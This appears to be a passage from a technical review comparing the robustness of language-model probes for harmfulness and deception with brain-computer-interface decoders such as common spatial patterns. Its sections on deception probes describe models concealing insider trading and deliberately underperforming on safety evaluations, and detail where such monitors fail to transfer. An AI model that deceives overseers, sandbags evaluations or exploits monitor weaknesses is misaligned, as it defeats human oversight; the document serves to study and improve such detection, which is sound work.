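A probe can fail as badly on a new dataset as in a long conversation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from two unfamiliar datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes for models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better than those for small models.

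Each of these unfamiliar datasets contains only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" here is the true-positive rate at the old threshold. Some of the loss could come from all the scores shifting together, but in at least one case a new threshold would not be enough. A probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another unfamiliar dataset. Catching any HarmBench prompts would have required a lower threshold, which would have flagged at least 10% of the Dolly prompts.

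The probes seem to have learned how harmful requests are usually worded. Wang and colleagues showed that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets without using a language model's activations. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

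Single words also affected the probes' output. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary. Probes trained on other layers had similar problems, and a small neural network did little better than the linear classifier.

Wang and colleagues' training data could explain much of the failure that they attribute to the probing approach itself. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in style, so a probe could separate them without using their meaning. The models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly, which suggests that the necessary information was available. Training on harmful and harmless requests with the same wording, as Tsatsos did, removes at least the shortcut of relying on style.

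### Deception probes on a new dataset

Early results for deception probes were very good. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple material, such as short role-play scenarios, and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes' AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

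Transfer looked much worse in a 2026 test on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) and then tested on the other two. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. On the other datasets, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUCs between 0.16 and 0.27, so they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

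These results do not contradict those for the large model. The small models were processing answers that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so they had not deceived anyone themselves. The datasets also look very different, since the role-play answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice with a fixed structure. Within the sandbagging dataset, the AUC was 0.99 or more even for a model with a billion parameters, which suggests that something simpler than deception distinguished the answers.

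The choice of layer and how the activations are processed may also matter. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used the same data source and one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probe, also trained on role-play, had an AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. They read a layer near the middle of the model, which earlier work had found best for transfer, while the other test read one about a quarter of the way through. On two insider-trading tests, their AUCs were 0.706 and 0.874.

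Yoo and Skapars then tested whether the activations lacked the information or the probe had picked the wrong direction. They reduced the role-play activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Within these 100 directions, probes trained on the new datasets reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information. They then used labelled examples from each new dataset to choose 8 to 15 of the components, but still fitted the weights to role-play alone. This raised the AUC on sandbagging to 0.832. So the role-play data could have supported a much better probe, but ordinary regression gave too much weight to features specific to role-play.

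There is also evidence for a more general deception direction. *Rift* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.873 when probes moved between formats of deceptive prompt within the same family of models. However, some of the transfer between families depended on prompt structure. For one pair of families, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 after a control for prompt length.

More flexible detectors can also fail on new kinds of input. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Transfer was best between tasks that looked similar. Training on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters helped with models that played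 chess badly on purpose, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues consider the possibility that role-play changes a model's beliefs. A model playing a company spokesperson might then sincerely believe that a product recall was due to packaging. The label "lie" would be wrong, and no detector could learn a consistent rule from it. The choice between the two readings of a flipped direction therefore affects how to label a probe's training data as well as how to interpret the probe.

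### A probe that transferred well

Some probes work on new material without adjustment. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They trained probes on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to predict from part of a model's reasoning which of four options it would finally choose. They then applied the probes to GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions.

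| Model | Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond without retraining | After fine-tuning the probe on 19 GPQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.77% | 67.78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.74% | 50.95% |

Guessing would give about 25%. The R1 probe reached 88% on MMLU itself, but the lower figure on GPQA doesn't necessarily mean that the probe failed to transfer. These accuracies are averages over the whole chain of thought, and on hard questions the model often settles on an answer only late in its reasoning. The comparison with fine-tuning is weak evidence, since 19 questions may be too few to improve any probe.

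These attention probes learn how much weight to give each token and combine the tokens' activations before predicting the answer. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached only 32% on MMLU, because information about the final answer is not present at every token.

The task probably helped too. Both datasets offer four lettered options, and the label is the letter the model goes on to choose, whether or not the model believes it or is playing a role. A deception probe has neither advantage. Even here, the probe's confidence still matched its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond only for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS it was too high, so a threshold chosen on MMLU would accept more wrong predictions than expected.

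## Spatial filters and probes built to ignore known disturbances

Many of the probes that failed in new conversations or on new datasets relied on something that merely accompanied the label during training, such as alarming words or the format of an answer. A brain decoder can rely in the same way on the alpha rhythm of the visual cortex. To prevent this before the decoder goes into use, Blankertz and colleagues (2007) measured the disturbance separately and chose spatial filters that cancel it. Their method extends common spatial patterns (CSP), which *Scatter-based common spatial patterns* (2023) still calls the most commonly used way to extract features from motor imagery.

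### How CSP finds its filters

CSP starts from trials already filtered to the frequency band of the motor rhythm. For each trial it computes a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per electrode. The diagonal entries give the power at each electrode, and the others show how strongly the signals at two electrodes rise and fall together. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the averages of these matrices over all trials of the first and second task.

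If v lists a spatial filter's weights, the filtered signal has an average power of vᵀΣ₁v in the first task and vᵀΣ₂v in the second. CSP looks for the filter with the largest share of its power in the first task:

R(v) = vᵀΣ₁v / vᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)v

A value of 0.5 means that the task makes no difference to the filter's output. Filters with values near 1 respond mainly to the first task, and filters with values near 0 mainly to the second. At a maximum or minimum, the derivative of R is zero, which gives

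Σ₁v = λ(Σ₁ + Σ₂)v

where λ is the value of R for that filter. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and standard software solves it with a single command. With 55 electrodes there are 55 solutions. Blankertz and colleagues kept the two with the largest λ and the two with the smallest.

The decoder's features are the logarithms of the filtered signals' power. Taking the logarithm makes their distribution roughly bell-shaped, which suits a linear decoder.

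A made-up example with two electrodes shows what such a filter does. The first electrode sits over the right motor area and picks up the motor rhythm plus some alpha. The second sits at the back of the head and picks up the same alpha plus noise of its own. The motor rhythm has a power of 4 when the user imagines moving the right hand and 1 for the left hand. Alpha has a power of 0.25 in both tasks, and the noise has a power of 1. If the three signals are independent, the covariance matrices (with a semicolon between rows) are

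Σ₁ = [4.25, 0.25; 0.25, 1.25] and Σ₂ = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 1.25]

The filter with the largest λ is v = (1, −0.2). It subtracts a fifth of the second electrode's signal from the first, which removes a fifth of the alpha. This raises λ only from 0.773, its value without the second electrode, to 0.778. If the filter subtracted more, the added noise would outweigh the alpha removed. CSP therefore leaves most of the alpha in the signal, which does no harm as long as alpha stays weak.

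### Why a filter's weights can mislead

The filter in the example, v = (1, −0.2), gives weight to an electrode at the back of the head that records no motor rhythm. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that some of the motor signal comes from there. To see where a signal comes from, researchers compute the filter's pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted source appears at each electrode. Blankertz and colleagues put all the filters into the columns of a matrix V and invert it, and the rows of V⁻¹ are the patterns. In the example, the filter's pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the motor rhythm at the first electrode only.

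Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, treat the problem for linear decoders in general. A single filter v can be converted into its pattern a with

a = Σₓv / s²

where Σₓ is the covariance of the recordings and s² the variance of the filter's output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings of the brain, because the raw weights partly reflect sources that the decoder uses only to cancel noise. The pattern is also a useful check on a new decoder. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, the researchers expect the patterns of motor-imagery filters to lie over the sensorimotor cortex. A pattern at the back of the head would suggest that the decoder had learned to read the visual cortex.

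Probes also have patterns. For Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, the pattern is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Maruyama and Pace used this difference as their probe's weight vector, so their probe could not cancel any disturbance that the two classes share. The distinction between pattern and filter also matters when measuring drift, because a rotation of the difference between the classes is a change in the pattern, and the best filter may rotate by more or less.

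### Adding the disturbance to the denominator

Ordinary CSP can only suppress what the calibration data contain. If the user was alert throughout calibration, the software has little reason to remove alpha. Invariant CSP adds the missing information by hand. The researchers record the disturbance, compute its covariance matrix Ξ and put it in the denominator:

Σ₁v = d[(1 − ξ)(Σ₁ + Σ₂) + ξΞ]v

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the disturbance gets. With ξ = 0, the equation is ordinary CSP. As ξ grows, the method selects filters that let less of the disturbance through, even if they separate the two tasks less well.

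The filters for the second task need a separate equation, with Σ₂ on the left. In ordinary CSP, a filter with a small share of power in the first task must have a large share in the second. But with Ξ in the denominator, the ratio can also be small because a filter picks up a lot of alpha, so taking the smallest solutions of the first equation could select the filters most exposed to the disturbance.

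In the two-electrode example, suppose the user closes both eyes for a short extra recording and alpha power rises to 9. With ξ = 0.5, the best filter changes from (1, −0.2) to about (1, −0.94), which removes nearly all the alpha. The table shows the power of the filtered signal during calibration and later, when the user is drowsy and alpha power is again 9.

| Filter | Calibration: right hand | Calibration: left hand | Drowsy: right hand | Drowsy: left hand |
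|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CSP | 4.20 | 1.20 | 9.80 | 6.80 |
| Invariant CSP | 4.88 | 1.88 | 4.91 | 1.91 |

A decoder that uses the ordinary filter would put its threshold at a power of about 2.2, halfway between the two tasks on the logarithmic scale. Once the user is drowsy, the power in both tasks is far above that threshold, and the decoder classifies nearly everything as "right hand". The invariant filter's output barely changes. However, this filter also adds more of the second electrode's noise, so during calibration the powers in the two tasks differ by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.5.

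### Tests on added alpha and on four people

Blankertz and colleagues first tested the method on motor-imagery recordings to which they had added extra alpha. They measured Ξ from about 40 seconds of EEG with the eyes open and 20 seconds with the eyes closed. The alpha added to the test data came from a different recording. They set ξ to 0.5.

| Strength of added alpha | Errors with ordinary CSP | Errors with invariant CSP |
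|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 11.4% |

The difference at double strength is large enough to be convincing, but those in the first two rows mean little. All the figures are consistent with a test of 140 trials, in which 1.4 percentage points would be two trials.

The two filters looked much alike, with their largest weights over the right motor cortex, but the invariant filter also had a spot of opposite sign behind that area, which subtracts activity from the back of the head. The difference was clearer in the patterns, where only the ordinary filter's pattern had positive values at the right rear of the head, showing that this filter was picking up activity from the visual cortex.

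This test favoured the method because the researchers had specified the expected disturbance in advance. In the second test, which was closer to real use, they trained decoders for four people on the recordings in which a diamond moved around the screen and tested them on the recordings with letters, where alpha was stronger. They chose ξ for each person by cross-validation, repeatedly training the decoder on part of the training data and testing it on the rest.

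Blankertz and colleagues call the improvement excellent, but their evidence is a graph of four people's error rates. For one person, cross-validation selected ξ = 0, which is ordinary CSP, so the gain comes from three people at most. For another, errors on the letter recordings above ξ = 0.5 were far higher than cross-validation on the training data had predicted, which shows how the choice of ξ can go wrong. Cross-validation can only measure the harm a high ξ does under the training conditions, not its benefit or any further harm under conditions missing from the training data.

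The researchers also calculated how the filter changes when a little of the disturbance gets into the calibration data of both tasks. For one value of ξ, which depends on the filter's d, the disturbance has no first-order effect on the filter's direction. This gives the method some justification beyond the tests, but only for small disturbances with covariance Ξ.

### Estimating the disturbance from other data

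A separate recording takes time and requires someone to know what to record. Stationary CSP instead looks for instability within the calibration data. Wojcikiewicz, Vidaurre and Kawanabe, in *Stationary Common Spatial Patterns*, divided each task's trials into short consecutive chunks and compared each chunk's covariance with the task's average. A chunk can have more power than average in some directions and less in others. They made all these differences positive, so that they could not cancel out, and averaged them into one matrix per task, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The denominator then becomes

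vᵀ[Σ₁ + Σ₂ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)]v

where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. A filter whose output power goes up and down during calibration scores worse than one with steady output.

They tested this on 80 beginners, who each did 300 trials with live feedback after calibration. Overall, stationary CSP made significantly fewer errors than ordinary CSP (p = 0.007). Most of the evidence comes from people with error rates above 30%, who could hardly control the device. People with error rates below 15% or between 15% and 30% showed no significant gain. Part of the gain in the group above 30% may be regression to the mean. If the researchers grouped people by their errors with ordinary CSP, some will have been in that group because they happened to get a poor filter, and almost any other method would have improved their results.

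The area under the ROC curve also improved, so the method did more than correct a shift in the threshold. With a single filter per task, one person's error rate fell from 39.3% with ordinary CSP to 19.3% with the stationary version. Ordinary CSP had built one of its two filters around an artefact at a single electrode, which had probably come loose. The stationary version replaced it with a plausible filter for the right hand. This person's error rate depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. It was 28% at λ = 0.1, 19.3% at 0.5 and 41.7% at 5. Cross-validation picked 0.5.

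Stationary CSP works without knowledge of the cause, but the disturbance has to come and go during calibration. It would have caught the loose electrode even if nobody had anticipated one, but it would miss drowsiness that sets in an hour after calibration.

Stationary subspace analysis has the same requirement. It assumes that the recording mixes stable sources with sources whose average or covariance changes over time, and it looks for combinations of electrodes that contain only the stable ones. The analyst has to choose how many combinations to keep. The basic method ignores the task labels, so in a BCI it could reject the signal itself, because the motor rhythm weakens and recovers as the user imagines different movements. Samek, Muller and colleagues (2012), in *Brain-computer interfacing in discriminative and stationary subspaces*, therefore looked for combinations that are both stable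 and useful for telling the tasks apart.

A maxmin approach prepares for a whole range of disturbances. Kawanabe, Vidaurre and colleagues (2009), in *A Maxmin Approach to Optimize Spatial Filters for EEG Single-Trial Classification*, define a set of covariance matrices that might occur and choose the filter with the best result in the worst case. In a simple version, a disturbance with covariance Ξ and any strength from 0 to κ might be added to either task. For a filter meant to respond to the first task, the worst case is then full strength in the second task and none in the first, so the ratio to maximise is

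vᵀΣ₁v / vᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂ + κΞ)v

This is invariant CSP with κ = ξ/(1 − ξ). The value ξ = 0.5 in the alpha test therefore prepares the filter for the disturbance at the strength the researchers measured, and ξ = 2/3 would prepare it for one twice as powerful. The maxmin approach still depends on the choice of set, because the filter has no protection against what lies outside the set, but making the set too large reduces accuracy to guard against things that never happen.

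Other people's recordings can supply some of the information missing from one person's calibration. Samek, Meinecke and Müller (2012) found in *Transferring Subspaces Between Subjects in Brain-Computer Interfacing* that the changes between training and test sessions are very similar from person to person, so a new user's decoder can ignore them from the start.

### The same calculation for a probe

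Blankertz and colleagues took the idea of an enlarged denominator from work by Mika and colleagues on Fisher's discriminant, so it carries over to linear probes almost unchanged. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. Fisher's discriminant chooses the weights w that maximise (w·δ)² / wᵀΣw, and the solution is w = Σ⁻¹δ. With a disturbance in the denominator it becomes

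w = (Σ + Ξ)⁻¹δ

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Harmful prompts exceed benign ones on average by 1 in the first coordinate and by 0.5 in the second, so δ = (1, 0.5). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the plain probe has weights (1, 0.5). If the second coordinate also responds to alarming vocabulary, and this disturbance adds a variance of 9, the coordinate's total variance rises to 10 and the weights become (1, 0.05).

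The table shows what happens if a batch of benign prompts with alarming words raises the second coordinate by 2. Each probe's threshold is halfway between the class averages, and the scores follow a bell curve.

| | Plain probe (1, 0.5) | Protected probe (1, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from benign average to threshold | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Shift caused by the disturbance | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| False-positive rate before | 29% | 30% |
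| False-positive rate after | 63% | 34% |
| AUC without any disturbance | 0.785 | 0.765 |

The disturbance pushes the plain probe's average score on benign inputs across the threshold but barely affects the protected probe. When the disturbance is absent, the protected probe's AUC is 0.02 lower than the plain probe's. Without a second coordinate, the AUC would be about 0.76, so the protected probe loses most of what that coordinate contributed.

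A developer could estimate Ξ for fine-tuning without labels by running the same prompts through a model before and after several trial fine-tunes and computing the covariance of the differences in activations. But these differences must not line up with δ. If fine-tuning moves activations only along the line between benign and harmful prompts, the formula returns the same direction as before, because no other direction contains information that separates the two.

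A large model may have many directions that a probe could use. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes, each on a different set of 500 comments, and compared their weight vectors. It concludes that many weakly correlated or even orthogonal directions can classify about equally well. That would leave many options for choosing a direction that avoids a known disturbance. But different weights do not prove that the probes use different information, since filters with different weights can have the same pattern. Comparing the ten patterns would show how much real choice there is.

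Training one probe on several versions of a model has much the same effect, without the need to compute Ξ. Suppose each version shifts all activations by a different vector. If each version contributes the same mix of harmful and benign examples, pooling them adds the covariance of these shifts to Σ, and ordinary Fisher's discriminant then gives (Σ + Ξ)⁻¹δ. Natraj and colleagues did something similar for the brain when they trained one decoder on ten days of recordings. The method is less suited to rotations, because the versions then have different δ and the pooled data give only an average of them.

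ACT-ViT, a system by Bar-Shalom and colleagues for detecting false statements, comes closest to such training among the monitors that Bakker and Louizos discuss. Its main network learns from labelled activations from several models and datasets. Each model has its own linear adapter in front of this network, so using the monitor on a new model still requires training an adapter.

A probe's design can also make it last longer, even when no disturbance has been measured. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. A Submodel probe trained on OLMo 3 at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while the AUC of a LoRA-based probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56. On Apertus 8B, a Submodel probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

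The researchers conclude that the relation between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture, but the LoRA probe's decline suggests that this relation also depends on the probe. The Apertus checkpoints also all come from pretraining, so they don't cover supervised fine-tuning, when the harmfulness directions in OLMo changed most abruptly.

### Measuring activations against fixed examples

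Bakker and Louizos avoid the model's own coordinates altogether. They choose a set of anchors, usually 300 example prompts, and describe each new activation h by its angles to the activations a₁, a₂, … of these anchors:

r = [angle(h, a₁), angle(h, a₂), …]

The probe's input is this list of angles. In the "global" version, h contains the activations from many layers joined end to end, so nobody has to choose a layer. The "local" version uses one layer at a time.

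If an update rotated all activations together or scaled them all by the same factor, the angles between them would stay the same. A probe that uses only these angles would need no correction, provided the developer also ran the anchors through the updated model. Adding the same vector to every activation would change the angles, because they are measured from the origin.

Bakker and Louizos trained the probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. To test the probes on updated models, they then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average drops in AUC across these four kinds of update, in hundredths.

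| Model | Standard probe | Local anchored probe | Global anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The global probes held up best, but invariance to rotation cannot be the reason. The anchor activations in this test were fixed at their values from the original model, so a rotation would have changed the angles between them and the new activations. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the global probes did not benefit. With 512 examples, their losses on the smaller model rose from 3.3 to 5.8 for QLoRA and from 3.6 to 6.5 for LoRA. However, recomputing roughly halved the local probes' losses on the larger model, so some of the drift there may have been a shared rotation.

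The number of layers is a more likely explanation. The global probe combined six layers, whereas the figures for the other two are averages over single-layer probes. If fine-tuning disturbs some layers more than others, a probe that uses all six can still rely on the less disturbed ones. The global probes also started with an AUC above 0.99, where the same loss of separation lowers AUC less. A standard probe trained on the same six layers together would show how much the anchors contribute.

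Anchors matter more when the probe moves to a completely different model. Standard trivia probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same number of coordinates. Anchored probes transferred well. For each new model, the researchers picked the anchored probe that had worked best across the other models. On one set of conversations, the chosen probe detected unsafe answers with an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for an anchored probe trained on the model itself. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) also uses shared anchors to transfer behavioural directions from one family of models to another.

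Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. GPT-OSS encoded the information, but in a different arrangement relative to the anchors. Losses were also larger at low false-positive rates. In one safety task, the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.890 after transfer, while the share of positives detected at a false-positive rate of 10% fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. None of these figures measures performance at a threshold carried over from the old model.

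### Disturbances that nobody measured

The main limitation of invariant CSP, according to Blankertz and colleagues, is that someone has to describe the disturbance in advance. Protection against one disturbance can also increase the risk from another, as the two-coordinate probe shows. If an update raises the first coordinate, rather than the second, by 2, both probes' scores rise by 2. The protected probe's false-positive rate rises to 93%, compared with 89% for the plain probe, because its threshold is closer to the benign average and it relies almost entirely on the first coordinate.

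Similarly, training on the opposite-day prompt did not protect Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe in the conversation about chakras. But a probe sometimes withstands disturbances it wasn't trained on. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on forced wrong answers also worked when the model played a character. Perhaps both situations moved the activations in similar directions, so measuring one was enough. A developer can check for this wider protection before relying on it by leaving one kind of disturbance out of Ξ and testing the probe on that kind.

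Invariant filters have not solved drift in BCIs. Years after the first invariant filters, Samek and Müller, in *Tackling Noise, Artifacts and Nonstationarity in BCI with Robust Divergences*, still gave poor robustness as one reason people rarely use BCIs outside laboratories. Blankertz and colleagues had already suggested combining invariant filters with adaptation during use. The software could keep updating Ξ from incoming EEG, without labels, and recompute the filters. An operator could do the same for a probe after each fine-tune, using the stored training activations for δ and Σ. This would work only while the old δ still describes the difference between harmful and benign prompts in the new model.

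## Reusing a decoder or probe without new calibration

Invariant filters can make a decoder last longer, but training it still requires recording labelled data. Regular BCI users therefore repeat calibration at the start of every session, even though the laboratory has recordings from all their earlier sessions. Krauledat and colleagues developed a method called zero training that builds the decoder from those recordings before the user arrives.

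### Filters that recur from session to session

CSP produces slightly different filters in each session, even for the same person. Krauledat and colleagues reasoned that a filter that recurs across sessions reflects something stable in the person's brain, while one that appears only once may reflect that day's noise. They took the three best filters for each of the two tasks from every past session (54 filters for someone with nine sessions) and looked for clusters among them.

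They measured the distance between two filters by the angle between them. The overall size of a filter's weights doesn't matter, because doubling them all only adds a constant to the logarithm of the power. The sign doesn't matter either, because power is a square. The distance between filters w₁ and w₂ is therefore

m(w₁, w₂) = arccos(|w₁·w₂| / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖))

This distance is 0 for filters that differ only in size or sign, and π/2, or about 1.57, for filters at right angles. For each filter, the researchers averaged the distances to its five nearest neighbours and called the result the γ-index. A low γ-index means the filter lies in a dense cluster.

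The researchers chose the filter with the lowest γ-index as the first prototype. The filter with the next-lowest index probably belonged to the same cluster and would have added little, so they divided the γ-index of every remaining filter by its distance to the chosen one. This raised the index of close neighbours and moved them down the ranking. They repeated this until they had six prototypes, then added six ordinary CSP filters computed from all the past sessions together. They used the old trials to fit a linear classifier to the 12 resulting features.

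The γ-index was a good forecast, since the prototypes with the lowest values separated the two tasks best in the new session. The lowest γ-index among randomly drawn filters would be between 1.12 and 1.22. Only the three people with the best control had prototypes below 0.7.

### A blind comparison with fresh calibration

Krauledat, Schröder and colleagues (2006) had already reported, in *Reducing Calibration Time For Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that an offline version of the method worked for a number of people. On stored recordings, it beat ordinary CSP even when CSP had up to 30 trials per task from the new session. Live use is a harder test because the user reacts to what the cursor does.

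Six experienced users, all members of the researchers' department, took part in the live test. Each began with three runs in which the zero-training decoder controlled the cursor. The researchers used data from these runs to train an ordinary CSP decoder with four filters. They then tested both decoders in random order over another eight runs, without telling the user which one was in control. Every run started with 20 trials to adjust the decoder's bias, followed by 100 scored trials.

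| Person | Past sessions | Past trials per task | Better decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| zq | 7 | 845 | Fresh CSP |
| al | 9 | 684 | Fresh CSP |
| zk | 7 | 240 | Fresh CSP, clearly |
| ay | 4 | 324 | About equal |
| aw | 13 | 1,075 | About equal |
| zp | 5 | 704 | Zero training |

Krauledat and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that skipping calibration did not reduce accuracy. The fresh decoder did slightly better on average, and the difference was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05) with only six people. However, the comparison favoured the fresh decoder, because the researchers had tuned its frequency band and time window to the same day's data. For most users, saving half an hour would still be worth a small loss in accuracy.

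In one of the two extreme cases, zk, each past session had only about 35 trials per task, so the old filters were probably noisy. In the other, participant zp kept changing her mental strategy, and during the day the most informative activity moved from the left motor cortex to the right. The fresh decoder got worse, while the zero-training decoder, which used 12 filters from different days, performed better. This single case suggests that a decoder built from several sessions may also handle changes within one session better.

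The name "zero training" is not quite accurate, because the method uses 20 labeled trials at the start of each run, which take about two minutes. Two of the six people needed them. For participant zp, the decoder's uncorrected output was negative on nearly every trial, so accuracy was near 50%, even though the decoder still separated the two tasks well. Both zp and zk needed a correction larger than the distance between the two tasks' average scores. Refitting all the weights on the same 20 trials failed for almost everyone, because 20 trials are too few to fit a classifier with 12 features.

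### Other people's decoders for a new user

Someone who has never used a BCI has no past sessions. In *Subject independent EEG-based BCI decoding* (2009), Fazli, Grozea and colleagues tried using recordings from other people instead. Their data came from 83 people, each with 150 trials of imagined left-hand and right-hand movements. Because the motor rhythm's frequency differs from person to person, they trained 18 small CSP decoders for each person, one per frequency band.

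When they treated one person as the new user and left out that person's data, 82 × 18 = 1,476 decoders remained. The final score for a trial x was a weighted sum of all their outputs:

h(x) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x) − b

Here cⱼ(x) is the output of decoder j. The researchers fitted the weights wⱼ to the other people's trials, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so only a few decoders contribute.

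The table gives error rates for the median user and for users at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Decoder | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the user's own data | 11.9% | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Weighted selection of other people's decoders | 16.0% | 29.3% | 40.7% |
| Plain average of all other people's decoders | 17.3% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Power difference between two electrode sites | 22.0% | 34.7% | 45.3% |

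Without calibration, the median user's error rate was 3.4 percentage points higher, and the increase was somewhat larger for good users. Users at the 75th percentile of error had error rates above 40% with or without calibration, so calibration would not have helped them. A plain average of the decoders did nearly as well as the weighted selection, which suggests that having decoders from many people matters more than the method of combining them. Most of the selected decoders came from people whose signals were easy to read, but a few came from weak performers.

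The test favored the personal decoders in one respect, because the researchers trained and tested them within a single session, where changes between days could not affect them. It also favored the reused decoder. The researchers set its bias b by subtracting the new user's average score over the whole session, which assumes equal numbers of left and right trials. A live system would have to estimate b from the first few trials, and Fazli and colleagues tested their method only on stored data.

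### A speller that starts from random weights

A decoder can even learn from scratch without labels if the task leaves few possibilities for what the user could be doing. Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this in *True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2014) with a speller controlled by listening. Six tones played in rapid alternation, 15 times each, while the user concentrated on one of them. The tone that the user attends to evokes a slightly different brain response from the others. Each trial of 90 tones selects one of six options, and two trials select a letter.

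The user concentrates on the same tone throughout a trial, so there are only six possible ways to label the 90 responses as belonging to attended or ignored tones. Without this constraint, there would be 2⁹⁰, or more than 10²⁷. The software starts with random weights and uses them to estimate how likely each of the six labellings is. It then refits the weights to all the data so far, counting each labelling according to its probability. It repeats these two steps five times after every trial.

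The decoder can also learn the task backwards and treat ignored tones as attended ones. To guard against this, the researchers ran five pairs of decoders, and the two in each pair started with opposite weights. The software used the decoder that made the recorded data most probable.

Ten people used the speller in blocks of 30 trials. The researchers reset the decoder's weights to random values before each block. At the end of a block, the software decoded all the earlier trials again with its latest weights.

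| Decoder | Correct selections | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on 30 labelled trials | 92.1% | 86% |
| No calibration, live | 67% | 52% |
| No calibration, reread at the end of the block | 80% | 69% |

Guessing would give 17% correct selections. In half of the 30 blocks, the user gained control (the start of three correct selections in a row) within five trials. In three blocks, the user never gained control.

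The frequent resets made the method look worse than it would be in practice. When the researchers joined each person's blocks into one long session and replayed it, the uncalibrated decoder was significantly worse than the calibrated one only for the first 20 trials. Near the end it was better for a while, because it had kept adapting while the calibrated decoder had become less accurate. The method needs no labels, but it takes 20 to 30 trials to work well and requires a task with a fixed structure, which free cursor control lacks.

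Few probes could learn in this way. A truth probe could use the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a monitor has no comparable rule for how many of the next 90 user requests are harmful.

### Applying a base model's probe to its successors

The simplest way to reuse a probe is to copy it unchanged to the new model. Tsatsos did this with probes for harmful requests, copying each from one of four base models to two successors. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1.

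The prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos sorted the prompt types into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and tested each probe only on groups left out of its training. The table gives the old probe's AUC on the base model and on the successor, and the AUC of a new probe trained on the successor. The last column shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated.

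| Base model | Successor | Old probe, base | Old probe, successor | New probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
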